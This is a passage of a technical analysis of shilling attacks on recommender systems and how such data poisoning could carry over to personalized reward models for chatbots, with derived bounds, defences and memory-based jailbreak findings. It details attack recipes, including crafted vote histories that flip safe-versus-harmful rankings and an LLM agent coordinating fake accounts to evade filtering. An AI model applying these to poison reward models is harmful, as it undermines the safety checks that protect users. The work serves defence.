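Working systems use more neighbours and discount short overlaps. Lam and Riedl's version takes the 20 most similar users who have rated the film, and if two users share fewer than 50 films, it multiplies their correlation by $n/50$, where $n$ is the number they share. With two shared books, Attack1's correlation would fall to 0.04, and the system ignores anything below 0.1. This is why fake profiles need filler. The prediction for user $u$ and item $i$ is then

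$$p_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_v s_{uv}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_v |s_{uv}|}$$

where $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating and $s_{uv}$ is the similarity between $u$ and neighbour $v$. What counts is how far a neighbour's rating lies from that neighbour's own average.

Williams tested the models against such a system, with 943 users and 1,682 films. About 50 random profiles raised a target film's predicted rating by just over 1.4 points, and the same number of average profiles raised it by 1.7. The average rating was 3.6, so either attack could lift an ordinary film to or near the top of the scale. The average attack does better because most people's ratings lean towards each film's average, so a profile built from those averages correlates with almost everyone's. The bandwagon attack did nearly as well with much less knowledge. Its selected items were the five most-rated films, including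 *Star Wars* and *Titanic*. So many people had rated these films that a fake profile overlapped with most users' profiles.

Love/hate was the most effective nuke attack, though it requires no knowledge. The likely reason, given the formula, is that the target's rating lies further below the profile's average than in other attacks such as random. A profile with 50 filler films rated 5 and the target rated 1 has an average of 4.92, so the target lies 3.9 points below it. In a random profile, whose average is about 3.6, the same rating of 1 lies only 2.6 points below.

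### A nineteen-fold increase that barely changed the average error

Lam and Riedl, who introduced the random and average attacks, used 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 MovieLens users. They chose 22 target films, from one with no ratings to one with 2,654, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users who pushed or nuked all 22 at once. They ran 24 experiments, covering every combination of attack, push or nuke, number of fake users, and two algorithms. The user-based algorithm is the neighbour method just described, and the item-based one predicts a rating from the user's own ratings of similar films.

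Their main measure was the number of target films among a user's top 40 recommendations, because half of all MovieLens searches for recommendations ended within the first 40 films. These are the results for push attacks with 100 fake users:

| Algorithm | Attack | Change in predicted rating | Change in target films in the top 40 | Rise in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | +0.83 | +1,649% | 0.009 |
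| User-based | Average | +1.30 | +1,918% | 0.019 |
| Item-based | Random | +0.07 | +229% | 0.004 |
| Item-based | Average | +0.47 | +117% | 0.010 |

Before the attack, the user-based algorithm put an average of 0.57 target films in a user's top 40. Adding 100 average profiles raised that to about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list and an increase of about 1,900%. Adding only 25 fake profiles raised it by 1,286%, two-thirds as large an increase as 100 did.

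None of the 24 attacks raised the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, by more than 0.023. The change was small because the error is averaged over the whole catalogue, and only 22 of the 3,404 films were targets. Researchers sometimes treat differences of this size as significant, so Lam and Riedl don't conclude that such attacks are invisible. But an operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss one. A developer who checks only a reward model's average accuracy on held-out comparisons could miss an attack for the same reason.

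The 100 fake users were only 1.3% of all accounts but supplied a quarter of all the ratings, because each rated every film in the catalogue, while a genuine user had rated 134 on average. Lam and Riedl concede that an operator could spot such accounts by their number of ratings alone. However, Williams's most effective average profiles covered only 3% of the films, so an attacker doesn't need profiles that long.

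Two other results are useful to a defender. Under the user-based algorithm, the fewer ratings a film had, the more an attack increased its appearances in the top 40, and popularity explained 87% of the variation. When Lam and Riedl raised the number of neighbours consulted from 20 to 500, the system became slightly easier to attack.

### Why item similarity resisted, and the attack designed to defeat it

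The item-based algorithm predicts Alice's rating of film $i$ as

$$p_{\text{Alice},i}=\frac{\sum_j s_{ij}\,r_{\text{Alice},j}}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

where $j$ runs over the films most similar to $i$ that Alice has rated. This is a weighted average of her own ratings, and no fake user's rating appears in it. If Alice has never given a film more than 3, no attack can push a prediction for her above 3. The attacker can change only the weights $s_{ij}$, by making two films look more alike or less alike than they are.

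Manipulating an item's profile is harder than imitating a user. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) points out that an attacker can write a whole user profile but can only add to an item's profile, because genuine users wrote the rest. An average attack also adds much the same thing to every item, so it changes the similarities between items very little. Poorly aimed attacks can even backfire. Lam and Riedl used random profiles to try to suppress films under the item-based algorithm, but those films appeared up to four times as often, which they could not explain.

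Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer the item-based algorithm. A year later, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, designed the segment attack to defeat it. The algorithm treats two films as similar if the same users rate both above their own average, or both below it. The similarity is a fraction whose numerator is

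$$\sum_u (r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)(r_{u,j}-\bar r_u)$$

A fake user who gives 5 to the target and to five horror films, and 1 to fifty other films, has an average rating of 1.43. The target and each horror film are 3.57 above that average, so the profile adds $3.57^2\approx 12.8$ to the sum for each horror film. A genuine fan with an average of 3.6 who gives 5 to both the target and a horror film adds about 2. Besides padding the profile, the low filler ratings pull down the fake user's average, which strengthens the tie between the target and the group's favourites.

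In the experiment, the group was people who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The attack raised the target's predicted rating much more for these people than for users in general, and more than an average attack did. It also worked well on people who had liked only two of the five films, and on a second group defined by films starring Harrison Ford. About ten fake accounts, 1% of the total, were enough to make the target appear much more often in horror fans' recommendations.

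The attacker needs no data from the system, since anyone can look up a list of well-known horror films. Williams adds that a broad attack produces odd recommendations, such as children's fantasy for a reader of motorcycle books, which lead to complaints. A segment attack instead recommends a horror film to people who like horror films. Its effect looks unremarkable when averaged over all users, so an assessor has to measure it within the targeted group.

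### Learned models and optimized profiles

Both of Lam and Riedl's algorithms work directly from stored ratings. Model-based recommenders, such as the $P=WR$ factorization that LoRe adapts, instead learn parameters from the ratings. Williams cites evidence that such models reduce most attacks to "mere annoyances", but later attackers used an optimizer to choose the ratings in their fake profiles instead of following fixed rules.

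Lin and colleagues developed Leg-UP, an attack that trains a generator network to turn copies of real profiles into fake ones. A substitute recommender estimates how far each fake profile promotes the target item, and a second network learns to distinguish fake profiles from real ones. The generator learns from both. They compared Leg-UP with seven other attacks on six recommenders and seven datasets, using 50 fake users each time. Leg-UP had the strongest effect in 30 of the 42 pairings of recommender and dataset. The segment attack, by then 17 years old, was strongest in eight and among the best two in 28. The average attack was strongest in only one.

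The results varied widely between models and datasets. On the same 943-user film dataset that Williams used, Leg-UP put the target into the top ten for 86% of users when the recommender was a standard factorization model, 18% when it was a neural network called NeuMF, and 1.5% when it was an autoencoder. Against that autoencoder on a dataset of car accessories, it reached almost 100%. An attack's success or failure against one model is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against another.

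Adding accounts had an equally uneven effect. On the film site FilmTrust, going from 25 fake users to 75 raised the share of affected users from 10% to 62%, but on three Amazon datasets, more accounts brought no consistent gain. Avoiding detection also weakened the attack. Without the network that checks whether profiles look real, the attack on NeuMF reached 56% of users instead of 18%.

Huang (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, tested an attack that uses only one fake user. The method starts with popular items and items that share users with the target, estimates which would help most, and adds up to 50 of them to the fake user's profile. Across three datasets and seven recommenders, this single profile achieved between 9% and 85% of the effect of the best rival attack with 50 profiles, and at least half in 16 of the 21 cases. For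 example, against an item-based recommender of car accessories, one profile put the target into the top 50 for 20% of users, compared with 32% for the best rival with 50 profiles. Older attacks usually achieved very little when limited to a single profile.

Sparse data partly explain this result. The average car accessory had 11 ratings and the average customer had given seven, so a fake profile with 50 ratings had about seven times as many as a normal one. In the home-improvement data, the average product had just over three ratings. Huang also gives no figures for the systems before the attack, so some targets may already have been in people's top 50. The result shows that one account can matter where genuine data are scarce, as they are for a reward model on an unusual subject.

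Many recommenders also use facts about people, such as age, gender and occupation. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, copied such facts from real users and generated ratings to match. With 50 fake users, the most successful of five target items went from no user's top five recommendations to the top five of 61% of users. But an optimized profile works best on systems built like the one the attacker practised on, and this attack depended heavily on how the recommender used the facts. It reached 13% of users in a version of NeuMF that merged facts and ratings at the start, and less than 1% in a version where the facts also had a separate route to the prediction. Against recommenders that used only ratings, the same profiles without the added facts were ineffective.

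All these attackers finished their profiles before submitting them. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a coordinating language model instead directs a group of AI agents that each run a fake account. It monitors the recommendations those accounts receive, and pauses or changes the plan when the target stops rising or the site seems to be filtering ratings. The researchers report that this attack promotes its target more strongly than earlier attacks with the same budget and needs no prior training.

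### From ratings to comparisons

None of these experiments used comparisons of chatbot answers, so the counterparts below are inferences from the formulas. The two kinds of data are more similar than they look, because a common way to train recommenders on clicks, described by Nguyen and colleagues, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair of a clicked and an unclicked item. The data differ in volume. A fake user who clicks on 50 of 1,682 films creates up to 81,600 such pairs, whereas a chatbot user creates one comparison per vote.

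Star ratings also contain information that votes lose. A profile that rates six films 5 and fifty films 1 implies 300 comparisons, each between a 5 and a 1, but votes would record a 5 against a 4 in the same way. The main purpose of the segment attack is to associate the target with the horror films, but it gives them equal ratings, which yield no comparison.

In the table below, the target is a kind of answer, not one exact text. "Target votes" are votes for that kind of answer, except in the love/hate row.

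| Attack | Inferred counterpart in comparison data | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random votes on ordinary prompts, plus target votes | There is no average rating to copy, and random votes pull the learned reward differences towards zero |
| Average | Votes with the majority on ordinary prompts, plus target votes | Sites often publish average ratings, but the attacker has to guess majority votes, perhaps with a public reward model |
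| Bandwagon | Votes for qualities that nearly everyone likes, such as clarity, plus target votes | Millions of people rate the same film, but few users judge the same pair of answers |
| Segment | Votes that a chosen group would cast, plus target votes | The direct tie between the target and the group's favourites |
| Love/hate | Votes against one kind of answer, whatever the alternative | Suppression as a separate aim, because every vote against one answer is a vote for another |
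| Optimized profiles | Votes chosen by their calculated effect on a substitute reward model | A fixed catalogue to search, and public records of what other users chose |
| Single profile | One account that votes on a subject where few others do | Items with only a handful of ratings, because a reward model also generalizes from related subjects |
| Side features | Votes that fit the facts or memories stored about the account | Simple fields to copy, because stored memories are free text |

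The biggest loss, which affects every row, is that an ordinary chatbot user can't vote for a harmful answer until the policy writes one, whereas a shop's catalogue already contains the product the attacker wants to promote. If one answer in a thousand is harmful and each prompt produces two answers, the user gets that chance about once in 500 prompts.

Filler matters less for comparisons than for ratings. In a user-based recommender, a fake profile has no influence unless filler makes it similar to real people's profiles. When a developer trains the shared part of a reward model on everyone's comparisons, a target vote enters the loss directly, whether or not the account resembles anyone. Filler then serves mainly to disguise the account, and votes that the model already predicts can do this while barely changing the model.

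P-GenRM is the exception because it scores answers partly by the preferences of similar users, much like the user-based algorithm that Lam and Riedl found easy to manipulate. Fake accounts would need to resemble the users they target. But the danger is smaller than in the recommender because the user's own preferences make up half the score.

LoRe and reward features are closer to the item-based algorithm, because a fake account can affect other users only through the part of the model that all users share. But Alice was protected because her predicted rating could never exceed her own highest rating, and rewards have no such ceiling. An attacker who changes a basis reward can therefore raise an answer's score above that of any answer the user has ever preferred.

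The segment attack matters most for these designs because the user weights can recreate the tie that comparisons lose. Suppose there are two basis rewards, one favouring blunt answers and one favouring gentle ones. Fake accounts first vote as lovers of blunt answers do, and the system gives them weights $w=(0.9,\,0.1)$. They then vote for the target kind of answer. If $p$ is the probability that the model gave to such a vote, one training step of size $\alpha$ changes the target's basis rewards by

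$$\Delta R = \alpha\,(1-p)\,w$$

so most of the change goes into the reward for bluntness. A genuine user with weights $w'$ sees the target's score rise in proportion to $w'\cdot w$. That product is 0.82 for someone who shares the fake accounts' tastes and 0.18 for someone with the opposite weights, $(0.1,\,0.9)$. The attack would affect the chosen group about four and a half times as strongly, much as the original attack affected horror fans more than other users.

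The calculation assumes that the weights are fixed and the two basis rewards are independent. In real training, the target votes also change the fake accounts' own weights, and both basis rewards usually depend on the same network, so some of the effect would spread to other users and answers. An attacker would probably choose the group whose tastes are already closest to the harmful answers, such as readers who like blunt descriptions of violence. Those users may also be the least likely to report the change.

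## How far an account's own history can move its reward

In the recommender experiments, attackers usually needed dozens of fake accounts because they wanted to change what other people saw. A user who wants harmful answers for themselves needs only their own account. How much that account can achieve depends on the model's reach, which is the set of personal reward functions that some preference history could produce. If no function in the reach scores a harmful answer above the safe one, no history can make the model prefer the harmful answer. For designs that mix basis rewards, a developer can calculate the reach, or at least a limit on it, with simple algebra. These limits are derived from the published formulas rather than measured, and they assume that the developer keeps the shared part fixed.

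### Weights that cannot be negative

Take a model with three basis rewards, and a prompt with one safe and one harmful answer. Subtracting the harmful answer's basis rewards from the safe answer's gives three differences, $d=(-1.0,\ 0.2,\ 3.0)$. The first basis reward favours the harmful answer, perhaps because it rewards bluntness. The second slightly favours the safe answer, and the third strongly favours it. A newcomer starts with the default weights $w_0=(0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.3)$, so the margin is

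$$w_0\cdot d = 0.4(-1.0)+0.3(0.2)+0.3(3.0)=0.56$$

LoRe's weights must be non-negative and sum to one. The margin is then a weighted average of the three differences, and an average can't be lower than its smallest entry:

$$w\cdot d \ \ge\ \min_k d_k$$

The worst case here is $w=(1,0,0)$, which gives a margin of −1.0 and flips the pair. But if all three differences were positive, no weights could make the margin negative. So no history can flip a pair that every basis reward ranks correctly, and a developer can check this by scoring the two answers with each basis reward separately, without searching through possible histories.

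That guarantee covers fewer pairs as the number of basis rewards grows. Bose and colleagues chose the number by validation, from values between 2 and 50. If each basis reward ranked 95% of pairs correctly and their errors were independent, five basis rewards would all be right on 77% of pairs, but 50 would all be right on only 8%. Real basis rewards share most of their network and will often make the same mistakes, so the true figures are probably higher.

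A history with a single comparison can be enough to reach the worst case. Suppose the chosen answer's lead is larger on the first basis reward than on either of the other two. Moving weight to the first basis reward then always improves the fit, and nothing in LoRe's formula for new users holds the weights near a default, so the best fit is exactly $(1,0,0)$. The comparison can be about any topic, such as gardening. The user doesn't have to write the answers either. Any pair works if its difference on the first basis reward is the highest or the lowest of the three, because the user can vote for whichever answer gives the right sign. If the three differences are equally likely to fall in any order, two pairs in three qualify, though with 50 basis rewards only one in 25 would.

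Later comparisons that favour other basis rewards would pull the weights back, so an attacker would have to vote consistently. But the weights don't have to reach $(1,0,0)$, because moving 0.14 of the weight from the third basis reward to the first brings the margin to zero.

There is good evidence that changing the weights alone can reverse many rankings. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with 20 scoring functions, called experts, which serve as basis rewards. The weights are again non-negative and sum to one, but a small network called a router sets them for each prompt. The researchers froze the experts and adapted only the router, using 50 comparisons that reflected a single taste, such as humour. Averaged over seven tastes, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 46% to 72%. For humour it rose from 30% to 81%, so at least half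 of the test pairs must have changed order. With only five comparisons, the average gain was 14 points.

The gain was only about 10 points when Wang and colleagues left out the training terms that make the experts differ. This follows from the formula, because if all experts gave a pair the same reward difference, every weighted average would equal that difference and no history could change the margin. More variation among the experts therefore improves personalization and also lets an account's history move the reward further.

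One of the 20 experts was most active on requests for illegal, harmful or sexually explicit help. A crafted history might train the router to give this expert less weight on those prompts. That may not matter much, because the expert was only about 3 points more accurate on them than the average expert. According to the paper's ethics statement, adapted models could bypass safety constraints, but the experiments did not test this.

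### Weights that can be negative

Barreto and colleagues put no such limits on the weights of their reward features. In the running example, the weights $(0.4,\ 0.3,\ -0.5)$ give

$$0.4(-1.0)+0.3(0.2)-0.5(3.0)=-1.84$$

which is lower than anything LoRe's rules allow. A more negative third weight lowers the margin further, without limit. The simple check on each basis reward also stops working. With differences of $(0.5,\ 0.2,\ 3.0)$, all three basis rewards rank the pair correctly, yet the same weights give a margin of −1.24.

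Negative weights let the model represent dislikes, such as a dislike of long answers. Barreto and colleagues also suggest that developers could add handcrafted features for agreed measures such as safety. But if the user's weight on a safety feature is as unconstrained as the others, a history that consistently favours less safe answers can make it negative, and the model will then reward harm. Adding the feature does not prevent manipulation by itself, and could give an attacker a more precise way to lower the margin.

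Short histories make this worse. The model in several of the paper's experiments had 32 features and adapted to 30 comparisons. When there are fewer comparisons than features, and the comparisons' feature differences are linearly independent, then for any set of votes, some set of weights agrees with every one. An unpenalized logistic regression then has no best fit, because doubling those weights always improves the fit. The weights keep growing until training stops, so how far a crafted history can move the reward depends on the number of training steps.

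Published designs differ a good deal in what they allow:

| Design | Limits on the user part | What this means for a safe and a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Weights are non-negative and sum to one | The margin can't fall below the lowest basis difference |
| Sparse mixture of experts | The same, with weights that vary by prompt | The same |
| PAL | Weights on prototypes are non-negative and sum to one | The same in one version, but not in the other |
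| Reward features | None stated | Any pair with different features can flip |
| PReF (reward factorization) | Apparently none | The same as for reward features |
| MRM | None stated, but training takes only a few steps from the default | Depends on the number and size of the steps |
| VPL | An encoder network produces the user's vector | No simple limit |
| SynthesizeMe | A language model writes the user's profile | No simple limit |

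The entry for PReF is inferred from Barreto and colleagues, who describe its architecture as the same as theirs and mention weights that sum to one only as a feature specific to LoRe.

The answer for PAL depends on which of the two versions described by Bose and colleagues is used. One is a special case of LoRe's formula, so LoRe's guarantee carries over. In the other, a neural network transforms the user's mixture of prototypes before the model measures its distance from an answer. The network can send a mixture of two harmless prototypes to a point that neither would reach alone, so checking each prototype doesn't show whether their mixtures are harmless.

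Barreto and colleagues count these restrictions as drawbacks because LoRe's rule makes the model slightly less expressive and PAL can't represent a user whose ideal point lies outside the range of its prototypes. Both criticisms are fair, but a defender may well accept the loss of expressiveness because the restrictions make the guarantee possible.

### The smallest change that removes the margin

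The worst case is a crude measure, because it ignores how far the weights have to move. Suppose a history changes the weights by $\delta$. The new margin is $0.56+\delta\cdot d$. A product of two vectors can't be lower than minus the product of their lengths, so

$$0.56+\delta\cdot d\ \ge\ 0.56-|\delta|\,|d|$$

The margin therefore stays positive as long as

$$|\delta| < \frac{0.56}{|d|}=\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{1.0^2+0.2^2+3.0^2}}\approx 0.177$$

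This is the smallest change that can remove the margin, and it works only if the weights move directly opposite to $d$, to roughly $(0.456,\ 0.289,\ 0.133)$. All three weights are still positive, so forbidding negative weights would not have preserved this pair's margin. If the weights must still sum to one, they cannot move in that direction, and the smallest change that removes the margin is about 0.193.

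For any other pair, the safe distance is its margin divided by the length of its $d$. A pair with a large margin can still be easy to flip if its $d$ is long. A pair with a margin of 2 and a $d$ of length 20 flips after a change of just over 0.1, so it is easier to flip than the example.

A developer could calculate the safe distance for thousands of test pairs and examine the pairs with the shortest distances, but an untested pair may be even more fragile.

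### Holding the weights near the default

A developer can limit the change by adding a penalty to the fit, a technique called ridge regularization. For a history of $m$ comparisons, the system then finds the weights that minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\bigl(1+\exp(-w\cdot d_j)\bigr)+\frac{L}{2}\,|w-w_0|^2$$

where $d_j$ again holds the reward differences in comparison $j$, and the number $L$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

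$$w-w_0=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)\,d_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded choice. Each factor $1-p_j$ is less than one. If no $d_j$ is longer than $D$, the sum can't be longer than $mD$, and so

$$|w-w_0|\ \le\ \frac{mD}{L}$$

With $D=1$ and $L=50$, eight comparisons can move the weights by at most 0.16. This is less than the distance of 0.177, so every history of eight comparisons is guaranteed to be harmless for this pair. Nine comparisons could move the weights by up to 0.18, so the guarantee does not cover them. If the weights must also sum to one, the distance rises to 0.193 and the guarantee covers nine comparisons.

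Nine comparisons end the guarantee but may not be enough for an attack. Suppose every comparison in the history has length 1 and points directly against the pair. When the margin reaches zero, the model gives each comparison a probability of 50%, so each one has half the influence that the bound assumes. This attack therefore needs 18 comparisons.

$D$ matters as much as $L$. In the example, $d$ has length 3.17, so a vote for that harmful answer would break the assumption that $D=1$. The developer would have to shorten such differences to length 1 before fitting. Otherwise $D$ is at least 3.17, the guarantee covers at most two comparisons, and six votes for the harmful answer are enough to flip the pair.

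The penalty also applies equally to honest and crafted histories. If a user's real taste is $(1,0,0)$, which is about 0.73 from the default, then with $L=50$ the model can't represent it until the user has supplied at least 37 comparisons. The median Chatbot Arena user supplied seven, so a penalty this strong would leave most people with something close to the default model.

The argument extends to altered-history attacks if we start from the victim's honest weights instead of the default. Adding $k$ false comparisons changes those weights by at most $kD/L$. Reversing the labels of $k$ honest comparisons has the same limit, because reversing comparison $j$ changes the loss by exactly $w\cdot d_j$, whose gradient is $d_j$.

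### Sum or average

The bound is too loose to be useful for long histories. With 500 comparisons, it allows the weights to change by 10, but the 500 most direct votes would move them by only about 1.7, because each vote has less effect once the model already predicts it. A change of 1.7 is still about ten times what the attack requires.

Dividing the sum of the losses by $m$ removes this problem. The condition at the minimum becomes

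$$w-w_0=\frac{1}{mL}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)\,d_j$$

and the sum is still no longer than $mD$, so $m$ cancels:

$$|w-w_0|\ \le\ \frac{D}{L}$$

With $D=1$, any $L$ above about 5.7 now protects the example pair against histories of any length. Averaging with penalty $L$ gives the same weights as summing with penalty $mL$, so the penalty effectively grows with the history.

Averaging has two drawbacks. First, the bound limits how far even 1,000 consistent, honest comparisons can move the weights, so the model never fully learns an unusual taste. Second, a single comparison moves the weights as far as 1,000 identical ones would. One comparison can move them by at most 0.02 under the sum with $L=50$, but by up to 0.167, about eight times as much, under the average with $L=6$. An averaged loss is therefore a poor choice if the main worry is someone slipping one or two comparisons into a new user's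 short history.

The published designs don't appear to use such a penalty. Bose and colleagues fit a new user's weights to a summed loss with no penalty, and their settings for PAL list a weight decay of zero for the user weights. Barreto and colleagues average the loss during adaptation but don't mention a penalty either. Without one, averaging offers no protection, because dividing the loss by $m$ doesn't change where its minimum lies.

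MRM's few gradient steps from its default weights work in a similar way. Cai and colleagues use a summed loss, so each step of size $\alpha$ moves the weights by at most $\alpha mD$, and after $T$ steps

$$|w-w_0|\ \le\ \alpha T m D$$

Two steps of size 0.01 therefore give the same bound as a penalty of $L=50$. The steps were limited so the model could adapt quickly to a new user, not to resist attacks, and a developer who later adds steps to improve accuracy will weaken the bound without warning. The bound also holds only for plain gradient steps. Bose and colleagues fit LoRe's weights with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step according to recent gradients, so it can take a large step even where the gradient is small.

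### Encoders and written profiles

All of this depends on the margin being a weighted sum, which it isn't in VPL. VPL has no fixed $d$ to measure against, and its encoder's vector $z$ satisfies no simple condition. In principle, a developer could bound how much the outputs of the encoder and the reward model change with their inputs and multiply the two bounds, but for large networks such bounds are usually far too loose to be useful.

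VPL's training objective includes a term that keeps the distribution over $z$ close to a standard one, but this term acts only on the training users' histories. It puts no hard limit on the encoder's output after training for a history unlike any of those, which is what an attacker would submit.

Experiments have tested encoders only on honest or randomly damaged histories, and the results vary widely. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's user vectors hardly changed when users supplied more comparisons. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that VPL's accuracy on one dataset matched the ordinary reward model's to two decimal places for all eight users, as if the user vectors had no effect. The paper also reports results for group preference optimization (GPO), in which another small network reads a user's comparisons. With 30 comparisons from a new user,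 GPO reached 83% accuracy, against 74% for the ordinary model and 85% for a separate model trained on that user's full data. Some encoders therefore respond strongly to a short history, which would presumably help an attacker too.

Poddar and colleagues found that VPL still beat the alternatives when they flipped 25% of the labels in a user's history, and that longer histories made it more robust. At 50%, it did no better than an ordinary reward model, because the labels no longer contained any information. The flips were random, so their effects largely cancelled out. An attacker would choose labels that all push the reward the same way, and the test doesn't show how such labels would affect VPL.

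In that study's experiments with the larger language model, the histories came from a fixed pool of 16 comparisons, much like a survey in which each user answers between two and eight questions. The fixed pool had a different purpose, but it could help a defender because it limits the number of possible histories. There are 12,870 ways to pick eight questions out of 16 and 256 ways to answer them, which makes about 3.3 million eight-question histories if order doesn't matter. A developer could run every one through the encoder and look for flips. Poddar and colleagues hope to replace the survey with preferences from ordinary conversation, which would be more convenient for users but would make this check impossible.

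VPL also has an optional scaling step, which is easily mistaken for a safety limit. It replaces the raw reward of an answer with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other answers in the data:

$$r_{\text{scaled}}(s,z)=\operatorname{average}_{s'}\ P(s \text{ preferred to } s'\mid z)$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1, so margins always lie between −1 and 1. Poddar and colleagues introduced this method to put all users' rewards on a common scale, which makes it easier to train one policy for everyone. They tested it on simulated robots, not on language models.

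Scaling limits the size of the margin between two answers but doesn't change its sign. Suppose the safe answer has a raw reward of 3, the harmful one has 1, and the only other answer in the data has 2. The scaled rewards are 0.73 and 0.27, so the margin shrinks from 2 to 0.46. If a crafted history swaps the two raw rewards, the scaled margin becomes −0.46. Scaling always preserves the order of the rewards, because for a given $z$ an answer with a higher raw reward has a higher probability of beating any other answer. It therefore doesn't affect which answer best-of-$n$ selection picks. In reinforcement learning, it can weaken the influence of a flipped margin, unless the developer gives the reward more weight.

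When the profile is written text, as in SynthesizeMe, there is no distance to measure, since adding the word "not" barely changes the profile's length but can reverse its meaning. The developer can read the profile, which helps, but still has to test how the judge behaves with it.

A language model may also ignore the history. Barreto and colleagues simulated a user who always prefers the more helpful answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted this user's choices 63% of the time with no examples and 62% with ten. The researchers suspect that such models rely on their own judgement instead of the examples. If so, a crafted history would also have had little effect on them. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and newer ones may be easier to influence.

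### Safety losses without an attacker

Ordinary preferences can also make a reward model worse at recognizing harm. Dong and colleagues, at Cambridge and Cohere, compared eight personalization methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS contains synthetic users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models to simulate users. The third dataset contains summaries of Reddit posts judged by the five most active human annotators. Where users disagreed strongly, the methods differed in accuracy by up to 36 points.

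To look for side effects, they took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, and fine-tuned it on each user's preferences. They then tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The paper reports a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks, which it calls a "personalization tax". These are the detailed results, together with those for one ordinary model trained on all users' data:

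| Training data | Model | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | – | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| P-SOUPS | One per user | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| P-SOUPS | One for everyone | 70 | 58 | 65 |
| Personal-LLM | One per user | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| Personal-LLM | One for everyone | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| Reddit summaries | One per user | 93 | 84 | 97 |
| Reddit summaries | One for everyone | 87 | 83 | 95 |

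On all three datasets, the model shared by all users did worse on safety than the per-user models, so the table doesn't support blaming personalization for the safety losses. The per-user models lost at most 10 points on safety, and their only 20-point loss was in ordinary chat. More likely, fine-tuning on data about style or summaries erased some of what the models had learned about safety. Contradictory labels probably added to the damage on P-SOUPS, where the shared model predicted only 49% of users' choices.

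The study also didn't test attacks, since nobody chose the data to make harmful answers score higher. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model's network separately for each user, with training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons, whereas LoRe adjusts a handful of weights after a few votes. The bounds above don't apply to a model whose whole network can change, and the size of these losses is weak evidence about designs with a frozen shared part.

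Ordinary style preferences lowered safety accuracy by up to 10 points without any attack, which gives an assessor another reason to include an honest history as a control.

Dong and colleagues' results also suggest that a tight limit on reach would poorly serve users who often disagree with the majority. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The ordinary reward model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, and a model trained for that user alone predicted 71%. A personalized model has to reverse most of the default rankings to serve such a user, and a limit strict enough to prevent that would leave the model usually wrong about what they want.

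## Evidence from assistants that remember their users

No published study appears to have carried out a complete attack on a personalized reward model. The closest tested systems are assistants with long-term memory, which put stored notes about a user into the prompt. In both, what an account supplied weeks ago changes the answers it gets today. Experiments on these assistants also measure the answers directly instead of inferring behaviour from a score.

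However, the policy reads the history as text rather than receiving a number that favours one answer over another, so there is no margin or reach to calculate. A memory also affects the answer only when the system retrieves it, usually because it resembles the question, whereas a user's weights in a design like LoRe apply to every prompt. The results below therefore carry over best to reward models that read text about the user, such as SynthesizeMe, P-GenRM and the research prototype that scores answers by stored ChatGPT memories.

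### Honest memories that weaken refusals

Memory can make an assistant less safe even when nobody is attacking it. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the harmless chat histories of ten fictional people and then asked them 750 harmful questions, most of them from existing safety tests. The benchmark, PS-Bench, covers five memory systems, each combined with five language models. The memory system added three memories to each question, and the control used the same prompt with no memories. An automatic judge measured the share of answers that gave usable harmful help, which the paper calls the attack success rate. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample of 160 answers.

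Honest memories raised the average rate in all 25 combinations, by between 15.8% and 243.7% in relative terms. The smallest increase was from 23.1% to 26.8%, for GPT-4o-mini with the memory system Mem0, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the memory system LDAgent. Retrieving more memories made the rate worse. For GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent, it rose from 25.1% with one memory to 31.2% with ten.

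Guo and colleagues explain this as "intent legitimation", in which harmless facts about a user lead the model to treat a request as if it had a harmless purpose. For example, a dangerous question about fire can look like a camping question when the prompt mentions the user's hikes. To test this, they added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness, to some histories. The rate rose above the no-memory rate mainly for harmful questions related to the added theme. The overall average barely changed, from 28.6% to 29.2% for GPT-4o with LDAgent, so the subject of the memories seems to matter more than the amount of conversation behind them.

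The other evidence for this explanation is weaker. Inside one small model, adding memories moved the internal representation of harmful questions towards that of harmless ones, but adding any harmless text might do the same. Guo and colleagues also tried a remedy that flags memories which might excuse a request and adds a written warning to the prompt. With GPT-4o-mini and a memory system called MemOS, it cut the rate from 28.7% to 19.6%. The rate for the same model with no memory was 23.1%, so the remedy must do more than cancel the effect of the memories. It probably works partly as an ordinary safety instruction, because the warning also tells the model to refuse several broad kinds of request.

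This explanation doesn't apply to a reward model that stores only weights, because such a model can't infer a motive from a hobby. A judge that reads a written persona could make the same mistake as these assistants and score a harmful answer higher because the persona makes the question seem innocent. PS-Bench also shows why a test of either design needs the honest-history control.

### Planting memories in one's own account

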